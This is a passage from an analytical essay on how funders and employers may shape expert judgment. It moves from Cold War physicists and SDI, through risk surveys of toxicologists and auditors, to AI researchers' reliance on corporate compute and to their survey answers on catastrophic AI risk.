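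The Pentagon had considerable control over when the public could read these conclusions. In September 1986 the group submitted a text it believed was unclassified, but SDI officials said about half of it was secret. Months of rewriting and negotiation followed. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* describes the report moving slowly through several departments while some SDI staff pushed for its release. But members of the group told The Harvard Crimson, in *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, that they thought the Secretary of Defense was holding it back while Congress decided SDI's budget. The reviewers removed some details of possible Soviet countermeasures, but George Pake, who led the society's own review, wrote that no existing secret information would overturn the basic conclusions.

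Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who also had access to secrets, disagreed. He wrote a 70-page criticism that was much more optimistic about beam weapons, then argued with the study's chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel, over ten technical points in *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*. His laboratory worked on such weapons, so his disagreement fits the idea that employers influence judgment. But two members of the study group came from Sandia, also a weapons laboratory, and they signed the report.

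### Roy Woodruff at Livermore

One of the sharpest disputes about SDI took place inside a weapons laboratory, among colleagues with access to the same secrets. They disagreed about the X-ray laser, a device that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. Edward Teller, the laser's most prominent advocate, wrote to the White House science adviser in December 1983 that it was entering its engineering phase.

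Roy Woodruff, who oversaw nuclear weapons design at Livermore, thought Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were giving officials far too optimistic a picture. He drafted a letter to correct it, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not send it. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985 but stayed at Livermore in a lesser job, and he later filed a grievance over his treatment there. The public did not hear about the dispute until 1987.

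Woodruff, who was neither a pacifist nor a petitioner, managed work that included the X-ray laser, and exaggerated hopes for it could have brought his programme more money. He tried to correct them anyway, which counts against the idea that a stake in a project always distorts a scientist's judgment of it. His superior blocked the correction and Woodruff ended up with less authority, which is evidence of pressure. Physicists outside the laboratory could not have known this, and could have taken the silence at Livermore for agreement.

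The physical society's study later supported his caution. It accepted that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser, but said that many of the physical concepts still needed testing and that nobody had proved the device could be useful as a weapon. By then Peter Hagelstein, the young physicist who had designed the laser, had also left. According to The Scientist's *So They Say*, he sold his house, called the laboratory to say he had the flu and went into hiding.

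In November 1986, Seitz complained that SDI's critics lacked experience of the research. Woodruff, who had as much experience of the X-ray laser programme as almost anyone, had given up his post a year earlier because he thought the programme's advocates were overselling it.

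## Surveys and experiments on employers and expert judgment

Physicists were not randomly assigned to Livermore or Cornell, so groups with different patrons may also have differed in other ways. Surveys of experts in other fields reduce this problem by asking the same question of many people with similar training but different employers. Experiments reduce it further by randomly assigning people an employer, or at least a client.

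### Scientists on nuclear waste

The survey closest to the physicists' case concerned nuclear waste. In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith analysed answers from 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, respondents at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

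Federal and state scientists differed even though both groups worked for governments. Federal agencies had produced much of the waste and needed somewhere to put it, while the states might have to take it. If employers influenced these scientists, the employer's stake in the waste probably mattered more than whether the employer was public or private.

The differences were statistically significant by the usual test, but a fairly small difference can be significant in a sample of 1,011 people. If the sample had split evenly into two groups, a gap of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question would have been enough.

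The respondents were apparently the same 1,011 described by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. They were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, and about 70 per cent of those who received the questionnaire answered it. The sample therefore came partly from a state where two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, employ many scientists. Sandia also paid for the 1991 report.

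Politics could explain some of the pattern. Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that for some elite groups, concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for deeper criticism of American society. If critics of American society also preferred to work at universities, risk judgments would differ by employer even if employers had no effect on them.

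Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found no such role for politics among their scientists. With other factors held constant, a scientist's position between left and right did not predict how risky he thought nuclear waste was. But those factors included whether he thought existing technology could make the waste acceptably safe, and whether he thought the only solution was to stop producing it. Those beliefs are very close to the risk judgment itself. If politics affects risk judgment by shaping those beliefs, holding them constant would hide its influence. The analysis also left out employers, so it can't show whether employers still mattered among scientists with the same politics.

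### Industrial doctors and thresholds

The threshold dispute from the fallout years returned in the late 1970s, this time over workplace chemicals. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a general rule for identifying and regulating carcinogens, and two months of hearings followed. Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, suspected that people's scientific positions at the hearings depended partly on where they worked. She interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, the specialists who measure and control workplace hazards.

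Eighty per cent of respondents in industry believed that carcinogens have a threshold, compared with 37 per cent in government. Lynn also asked whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that endangers people. Twenty-seven per cent of those in industry said yes, as did 52 per cent in universities and 69 per cent in government.

She sampled people at random within each profession and type of employer, so a difference between fields is a less likely explanation here than for fallout. The gaps also remained when she allowed for age, sex, region, religion and family background.

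The government's scientists cannot be assumed to have been more neutral than industry's, because agencies had rules to defend just as companies had products. Most of the university scientists, like those in industry, believed in thresholds, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence for either model.

Two-thirds of the industry scientists wanted the rules protecting workers from cancer to stay as they were, and 89 per cent supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, so they were not simply repeating their employers' complaints about regulation. But 80 per cent of government scientists wanted the rules protecting workers made stricter. The two groups therefore disagreed about policy at least as much as about thresholds.

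Lynn did not compare scientists who had the same politics but different employers, though her figures allow a rough estimate of how much politics could explain. Among the 75 people whose votes and views on thresholds she tabulated, 31 of 39 Reagan voters believed in thresholds (79 per cent), compared with 18 of 36 Carter voters (50 per cent). In industry, 74 per cent had voted for Reagan. Even if no government scientist had, and only the vote mattered, about 72 per cent of industry scientists and 50 per cent of government scientists would have believed in thresholds, a gap of 22 points compared with the actual gap of 43.

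On this estimate, politics explains at most about half of the difference between industry and government. A vote is a crude measure of politics, and a better one might explain more. The rest of the difference does not necessarily mean that employers changed their employees' views, because a hygienist who already thought small doses were harmless would have found it easier to take a job with a chemical company, whichever party he voted for.

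### Toxicologists in three countries

Three later surveys asked toxicologists about the animal tests on which their field depends. In the first, published in 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version by Neil (Kraus's later name), Malmfors and Slovic, described an "affiliation bias": toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated some of the questions in a Canadian survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and a British one, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996).

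The table gives the percentage who agreed that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in people.

| Country and sample | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists were the most doubtful in all three countries, but the difference was much smaller in Canada and Britain. In each of those two surveys, the gap between industry and universities could be due to chance. Only about a third of recipients returned the questionnaires.

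Respondents also answered a second question, which did not mention cancer, about whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's. In Canada, 68 to 72 per cent of each of the three groups agreed. When the question said that the study had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry but by only 12 or 13 points elsewhere. In Britain it fell by 22 points in industry and 15 in government, and rose slightly in universities.

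A toxicologist who distrusted animal tests in general should have been sceptical of both statements. Industry toxicologists mostly trusted the tests except when the results were bad for manufacturers, as one would expect from motivated reasoning.

There is also a scientific explanation. Laboratories give animals very large doses, which can cause tumours by damaging tissue in ways that small doses would not. In the British survey, 86 per cent of toxicologists thought such effects made animal studies overestimate the cancer risk to people. Toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing products, so they may have had better reason than university researchers to distrust a positive result.

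Slovic and colleagues warned that they could not separate the effect of employer from that of experience. In Britain, employers also differed in their share of women, who generally rated risks higher, but this difference explains little. Women made up 38 per cent of the university toxicologists and 23 per cent of those in industry. Even if women had been 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept the cancer finding, that would have accounted for only 3 points of the nearly 10-point gap.

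The British survey also shows a weakness in Lynn's question about thresholds. Only 32 per cent of its toxicologists believed in a threshold for carcinogens that damage genes directly, but 76 per cent believed in one for carcinogens that work in other ways. Some of Lynn's respondents may therefore have disagreed because they were thinking of different chemicals. Radiation damages genes directly, so the physicians who expected a threshold for fallout held a view that most British toxicologists of the 1990s would have rejected for a comparable chemical.

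None of these surveys recorded what people believed before they were hired. A better survey would compare new employees with people who had worked in the same place for 20 years. If companies hire people who already agree with them, the gap between industry and universities should exist from the first week. If the work changes minds, new employees should resemble their university colleagues at first, and the gap should widen with time. But the gap could also widen because doubters leave, so researchers would have to follow the same individuals, including those who left.

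### Giving people a side at random

An experiment can rule out selection by randomly assigning people to one of two employers. The two groups should then hold much the same opinions beforehand, so any large difference afterwards must come from the role.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a lawsuit in which a Texas motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Students in 94 pairs read the same evidence from the case, then tried to agree on a settlement, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver. If they failed, the award a real judge had made applied, less the costs of delay. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted that award, with a small bonus for a close prediction.

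Students who knew their roles before reading the evidence predicted awards that differed by an average of $18,555, with those playing the motorcyclist expecting more. The difference was $6,936 among students who learned their roles after reading the evidence. Of these pairs, 6 per cent failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start.

The bonus for accuracy helps separate what the students believed from what they argued. Suppose a student playing the motorcyclist expects the judge to award $30,000. She may well demand $45,000 from the other side, but she gains nothing by writing $45,000 as her private prediction, and she will probably lose the bonus. If the students had only been arguing their side, their predictions should have been about the same whichever side they were on. A gap between the two sides' predictions, despite the bonus, suggests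 that they believed what they wrote.

The bonus was only a dollar, so some students may not have tried very hard, but carelessness would have scattered the predictions in both directions, not made one side's consistently higher. The order of events also had a large effect, although the bonus was the same for everyone. The students seem to have interpreted the evidence to suit their side as they read it, and to have found this harder once they had formed an opinion.

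Auditors are a closer comparison with scientists because their profession requires impartiality. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of a fictional company for sale, some of them acting as auditors for either the buyer or the seller. The seller's auditors reported higher values. The experimenters then offered the auditors a reward for privately matching the judgment of impartial experts, but the seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30 per cent higher than the buyer's auditors did.

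The other experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the largest accounting firms. They judged whether a company's accounts complied with the accounting rules, some imagining that the company had hired them and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounts. Professional training had evidently not made them immune to the influence of even an imaginary client.

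### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine offers evidence from real sponsors with money at stake. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined earlier comparisons of drug and medical device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would.

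The reviewers did not find that the sponsored studies were generally worse on the usual checks of trial methods. A company can influence the result in other ways, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or by not publishing a disappointing trial. Companies may also fund trials of products that already look promising, which would make sponsored results more favourable without any bias. The reviewers could not measure how much of the difference this explains.

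The review is weakest on harm, the subject most relevant to weapons and fallout. Its estimate of how sponsorship affected findings about side effects was too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies were more or less likely to report reassuring results. It also compared published studies and did not measure what the researchers privately believed. For the physicists, it is better evidence of how a patron can influence findings by controlling research, as the AEC controlled fallout measurements, than of motivated reasoning.

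### From a short task to a career

The experiments make it much less safe to infer that an AEC scientist was unbiased because he said the same thing in his letters as in his speeches. He was probably not censoring himself, but students in the experiments acquired a sincere bias within an hour or so, for very little money. Historians therefore don't need to find greed or dishonesty before they suspect motivated reasoning.

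The experimenters, however, told participants which side they were on, and it was obvious which answer would help that side. Their position resembles that of an AEC official who had to defend the tests, or of Teller at Livermore, much more than that of a professor who studied atomic nuclei with Navy money and whom nobody had asked to defend anything. In 1949 the AEC was divided over the hydrogen bomb, so the bomb's opponents could not have known which answer would please it.

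A career lasts decades, which could make the effect stronger or weaker. A weapons physicist's salary, friendships and reputation depended on his laboratory, so he had far more reason to believe in its work than a student with a dollar at stake. But he also had expert colleagues who could check his calculations, and some of his errors would become obvious, because a faulty bomb would fail in front of witnesses. No test could show an AEC scientist that he had underestimated the leukaemia caused by a tenth of a rad. Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists most at the limits of their expertise. Any bias among physicists should therefore have been greater on fallout, or on how the Soviet Union would respond to a new weapon, than on whether a design would explode.

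Historians could apply the finding about the order of events by comparing geneticists with physicists. Geneticists such as Stern had learned to think of radiation as harmful before the government funded them, and they kept saying so afterwards, as the lawsuit experiment would predict. The experiment would also predict that physicists who trained after 1945, and first read about nuclear weapons when the military was already funding their field, were the most comfortable with the weapons. The pledge against SDI counts against that prediction, because so many graduate students signed it. But few of them worked on SDI, so most had not yet taken a side when they first read about it.

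## AI researchers' dependence on company compute, funds and pay

Several writers have compared Cold War physics with artificial intelligence (AI) research today, because a few technology companies own much of the equipment and employ many of the researchers. Like the armed services, those companies have their own uses for the results. AI researchers may depend on companies for jobs, grants, or compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models), and a researcher can rely on them almost entirely for one of these and very little for another.

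### Models, jobs, compute and pay

Companies make nearly all of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models for 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of these, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. However, Epoch AI picks models partly for state-of-the-art performance, which usually takes a lot of money, so the list leaves out most of what university theorists do.

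The figures for new PhDs are less one-sided. In 2010, about half of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, government or universities went to industry. That share reached 77 per cent in 2022 and fell to 65 per cent in 2024. Companies hired 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number hired by universities rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the popular story of a "brain drain" from universities.

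*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model by Jurowetzki and colleagues, based on nearly seven million papers. In the model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A hundredfold difference can still mean few departures. If only one veteran in 10,000 leaves each year, the rate for the younger group is one in 100. Universities could be keeping more of their new graduates while losing a small number of their most influential researchers.

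It is harder to measure how compute is split between companies and universities. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals 17.1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That total doesn't show how much a professor can use. But the models that take the most compute to train come from companies. Schneier and Sanders report that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025. In March 2026 they expected the figure to reach $650 billion that year.

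In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson showed in *Science* that companies already made the largest AI model of the year 96 per cent of the time. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* reports their finding that American government agencies other than the Defense Department gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, the same amount Google had spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019.

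Private investment has since grown much larger. Quartz, reporting on the 2026 index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. That figure is a poor measure of research funding because the money also pays for sales staff, buildings and electricity.

Universities could not match the biggest pay offers from companies. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A professor earning, say, $200,000 a year would need 1,250 years to make as much. Few company researchers can earn anything like that, so the offer isn't a measure of the usual gap between company and university pay. Schneier and Sanders also cite evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20 per cent less by letting them publish. On that figure, someone offered $300,000 for secret work would accept about $240,000 for work they could publish. Researchers evidently value publishing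 as well as money, which gives universities some chance of keeping them.

### Company money in research papers

Companies look much less dominant in the acknowledgements of research papers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (December 2025), Gnewuch and Ruas examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on the years 2018 to 2022. They used a database of the funders named in each paper's acknowledgements and classed any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry. They checked the frequent names by hand and used software to match the rest.

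About 10 per cent of the papers had industry funding, 51 per cent had only public or non-profit funding, and the rest named no funder. The industry share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. On this measure, AI researchers have a much wider choice of patrons than physicists had in the 1950s.

The measure misses a lot, though. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and free computing time may go unrecorded. Company employees have little reason to list their salaries as funding, so some of the papers that name no funder probably came from company laboratories. Earlier research that Gnewuch and Ruas cite looked at authors' financial ties instead. In top AI journals, 59 per cent of papers about ethics and society had at least one author with ties to a large technology company.

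Industry-funded papers receive more citations. Their median was 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 and 2 per cent of the other two groups. This comparison is less reliable, because the percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h for which h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The h5-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the division favours small groups, and the industry-funded group was much the smallest.

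Funding type also explained very little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between the two, and took this to mean that funding accounted for 13.3 per cent of the variation. That share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2 per cent.

Their evidence that industry-funded research is insular is even weaker. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average for all funding types, but papers with public or non-profit funding and papers with no funding each favoured their own group more strongly. Companies also seem to have had little effect on how far back researchers read. Industry-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding (about seven weeks older) and 5.03 years for unfunded papers.

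### Whittaker's parallel with the Cold War

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, has made the fullest case that companies now fill the military's former role as patron of research. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the AI advances of the previous decade came from concentrated data and compute, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. A handful of companies owned the data and compute, which gave them influence over the direction of AI and over the universities that wanted to study it. This influence let them shape what the public knows about AI and the businesses behind it.

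In the commentary *The steep cost of capture*, Shah (2025) argues that AI researchers need good relations with industry to succeed in academia, because they depend on data and computing time that companies donate. To keep those relations, she argues, researchers praise the technology and ostracise sceptics. In her view, they still look impartial, which helps the companies win government money for AI, most of which then returns to the companies.

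Whittaker's examples include company-sponsored doctoral programmes, company offices on university campuses and a partnership between the National Science Foundation and Amazon to define "fairness". Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* also describes her criticism of a national AI commission that included technology executives and called for "democratizing" access to AI research. Wider access could mean more public money for computing time, which the executives' companies sold.

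For the Cold War half of the parallel, she argues that the military shaped academic knowledge and used its influence to "punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency". Her references include Seymour Melman's 1970 book *Pentagon Capitalism* and a 1988 article on the militarisation of universities. She also cites two press reports on Star Wars, one from 1986 about an official looking for like-minded researchers and one from 1992 about the Army accusing a critic of the programme of falsifying his credentials.

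Star Wars is an awkward example for her because thousands of professors publicly refused the programme's money despite officials' threats. The best-known punishments of the 1950s fit her account of dissent better, but the government usually carried them out by withdrawing security clearances, which a technology company cannot do. Matias draws a similar parallel from Benjamin Wilson's history of arms control advisers. Those advisers may be more like an AI professor with a consulting contract than one who only needs donated computing time.

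Whittaker is most convincing about equipment. A researcher who needs a company's machines has a reason to stay on good terms with it, regardless of how military funding affected physicists. But counts of models and grants can't show whether researchers praise AI for that reason.

### The Pentagon still pays

The military still pays for academic AI research. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, report that the Defense Department asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. To find out what it wanted, they collected 7,187 of the department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. They searched and sorted these with software, then read selected ones closely.

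Many of the invitations described the work as basic research but gave it a military purpose. A 2024 fellowship named after Vannevar Bush was for "ambitious 'blue sky' research" without particular products in mind, but the research also had to relate to long-term national security needs, and the programme aimed to train students for the defence workforce. Another call for basic research concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem", in which an agency praises the progress of a military technology, admits that a difficulty remains, and uses it to justify more research.

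These documents show what officials hoped to get, which may differ from what researchers did with the money. Widder and colleagues chose the documents to illustrate an argument, so their examples can't show how common such language is. They acknowledge that a study of the grants the department awarded would add to their own.

Some universities still depend heavily on the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research, gets 42 per cent of its research funding across all subjects from it. In June 2025 three university associations and 12 institutions sued the Pentagon over a planned cut in its reimbursement rate, according to Jewish Currents' *Higher Ed's Bad Bargain* (2025). The lawsuit shows that universities will openly oppose this patron, at least over money. They would have had less reason to sue if they could easily have replaced its funding.

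### How the two kinds of dependence compare

The table compares physicists around 1950 with AI researchers in 2025 and 2026. The last column shows which group seems more dependent on its main patrons.

| | Physicists | AI researchers | More dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patrons | A few defence agencies supplied over 90% of academic funds | Several companies, plus governments and foundations | Physicists |
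| Outside options | Other universities, mostly with the same agencies' money | Rival companies, universities and non-profits, but few can train a leading model | Physicists in general; AI researchers for work on the largest models |
| Secrecy | Law kept weapons work secret; much basic research was open | Companies withhold details of their models | Physicists in weapons work; AI researchers in basic research |
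| Control of equipment | The AEC paid for accelerators that visiting scientists could use | Companies own the largest computers and use them for their own products | AI researchers |
| Pay | Modest salaries; advisers often worked for nothing | Companies can pay far more than universities | AI researchers |
| Dismissal and exclusion | Losing a clearance ended all weapons work | A company can dismiss staff or cut off access, but rivals can still hire them | Physicists |

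AI researchers are most clearly worse off than postwar physicists in their access to equipment. The AEC built its accelerators for physicists to use, but technology companies have customers waiting for computing time, so every hour they give a professor is one they can't sell or use themselves.

Company secrecy affects more of the research in AI than military secrecy did in physics, though the penalties for breaking it are usually lighter. A physicist without a clearance was shut out of bomb design but could read most of what other physicists learned from accelerators. In AI, the secrecy extends to the leading models, which are the field's main objects of study. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Outsiders can often use such a model through the company's servers, but they can't see how the company made it.

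Open models don't remove the dependence, because a researcher who downloads a finished model still can't afford to train the next one. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2025), in *AI Infrastructure*, reprints the summary of a 2024 *Nature* article by Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. The three accept that open models let outsiders inspect and build on existing systems, but argue that openness alone leaves power as concentrated as before.

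High pay gives company researchers more to lose by leaving, especially if they own shares in their employer. But someone who has been very well paid for several years can afford to resign, which few physicists at Los Alamos could do.

A company can dismiss a researcher more easily than a university with tenure can, but dismissal is less likely to end a career than losing a security clearance was. According to Biometric Update, Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she criticised its work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A year later she opened her own institute with $3.7 million from several foundations. That was about 1.5 per cent of what Meta reportedly offered a single researcher, enough to fund criticism of large models but not to train a competing one.

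### Have companies changed what AI researchers study?

Company money could be redirecting AI research the way Forman thought military money redirected physics, even if every researcher feels free. Ahmed worries particularly about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The *Science* study found that 91 per cent of the leading models on them came from industry. A young researcher who wants to be noticed has good reason to work on whatever those tests measure.

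The military once had a similar influence. Widder and colleagues cite research by Gururaja and others, which found that natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, changed course when the Defense Department moved from funding researchers patiently to judging them by benchmarks. Companies therefore did not invent this way of steering AI, and a public funder could use it too.

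Direct company grants, however, do not seem to have pulled researchers into a few subjects, since companies spread those grants much as researchers were already spreading their work. In the conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, language was the subject of 31 per cent of industry-funded papers and, by their count of articles, about 28 per cent of all papers. Computer vision was the subject of 27 per cent of industry-funded papers and about the same share of all papers.

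Industry-funded papers made 77 per cent of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75 per cent for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 per cent for unfunded ones. Gnewuch and Ruas take this similarity as a sign that companies influence everyone, but all three groups could equally have been following the same discoveries. As with Forman's thesis, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

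Shah offers an innocent explanation for why researchers followed the companies into large models. He cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. If Sutton is right, AI researchers would have wanted more compute whoever paid for it, as particle physicists wanted bigger accelerators. But methods that depend on more compute can only win if somebody pays for it, and companies had reasons to do so that a university might not have had.

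He also objects that Whittaker describes a few entrenched giants, when newer companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have also built leading models. He thinks the boom looks more like a race between old and new firms than a plot by monopolists. A researcher who dislikes Google's priorities can move to a rival company, an option that physicists in 1950 did not have with the American government.

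Competition makes it easier to leave an employer, but it protects a research topic only if the competitors want different things. If five companies all want a better chatbot, a researcher who prefers another subject may get five job offers but no funding for that subject. The Cold War state was also less unified than the objection implies. The Navy, the Air Force and the AEC each ran their own research programmes, which gave physicists more places to ask for money, but all three still wanted to strengthen the country against the Soviet Union.

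AI researchers with other patrons offer a better test. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose code, data and development process are public. Schneier and Sanders say its makers wanted a trustworthy model for industry and public administration that respected data licences and included local European languages, and weren't trying to match the largest company models. These priorities differ noticeably from those of a company racing for the best benchmark score. But a smaller budget could also explain the modest aims, and one project can't show what a whole field would do with public money.

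Smaller models can also get good results. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. OLMo has nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its makers relied on carefully selecting and cleaning data. With other patrons, more researchers might have worked on such methods sooner.

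Companies affect research agendas most clearly by limiting which questions outsiders can answer. Thompson gives the example of checking a company's model for fairness. One way is to build a different model for comparison, but few universities have the resources. Outsiders also can't reproduce a company's results or confirm its safety claims when the training code is secret. Lewis had a similar problem in the 1950s, when he could choose to study fallout but relied on the AEC for measurements of it.

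## Whether AI researchers' views of risk follow their employers

If working for an AI company changes how researchers judge AI's dangers, company staff should answer surveys differently from university researchers with similar training. Several teams have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, but they rarely break down their headline results by type of employer.

### The large surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the project emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. The project asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe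 loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

Neither Portfolio nor AI Impacts' own announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, breaks these figures down by employer. The sample would be poorly suited to that comparison anyway, because AI Impacts found its respondents through published papers and the leading companies have been publishing less. AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably under-represented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias among those invited, but it can't correct for company researchers who weren't invited because they had stopped publishing.

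In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named controlling AI or aligning it with human values, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation.

These answers don't contradict AI Impacts' figures. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about fraud. Asking for only one worry would miss extinction if it came second, while asking for its probability makes every respondent consider it.

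The London team emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. Its stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 5.3 per cent finished it. Of the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, which leaves at most about 980 in companies. O'Donovan and colleagues expected worries to differ by sector because employers have different incentives, and tested for this, but the 3 per cent figure covers all sectors combined.

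Tech Brew (2025) reports one comparison by employer from the same survey, on whether companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data. Twenty-five per cent of people in the AI industry said yes, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. The industry's answers leaned towards its own interest, as one would expect if employers influence views, but the gap was small and the question was about data rights, not risk.

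In a more recent and much smaller poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. With 103 people, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points, so comparing researchers by employer would be very imprecise.

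### A small survey that compared employers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives answers by type of work. Field emailed 1,090 people, and the 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average for four of the statements.

| Statement | Industry | Universities | AI safety researchers |
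|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they were slightly less confident about turning AI off and more favourable to safety work. These gaps mean little because apparently only 14 people from industry answered (every industry average in Field's results is a whole number divided by 14). With a group that small, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.7 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, more than twice the actual gap.

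The safety researchers differed from everyone else far more than industry researchers differed from university researchers. There seem to have been only seven of them, and most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, so they were hardly typical. But the pattern resembles the fallout dispute, in which a scientist's field predicted his view of small doses of radiation at least as well as his employer did.

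Field's categories also obscure which respondents worked for companies. Respondents chose one description of their work, so a safety researcher at an AI company probably counted as a safety researcher and not as industry. This removes the most worried company staff from the industry group.

Academics may also discount extreme risks for reasons unrelated to money. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. University researchers learned to value rigorous present results over predictions. If company staff are more worried than academics, this habit could explain the difference.

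### Letters, essays and resignations

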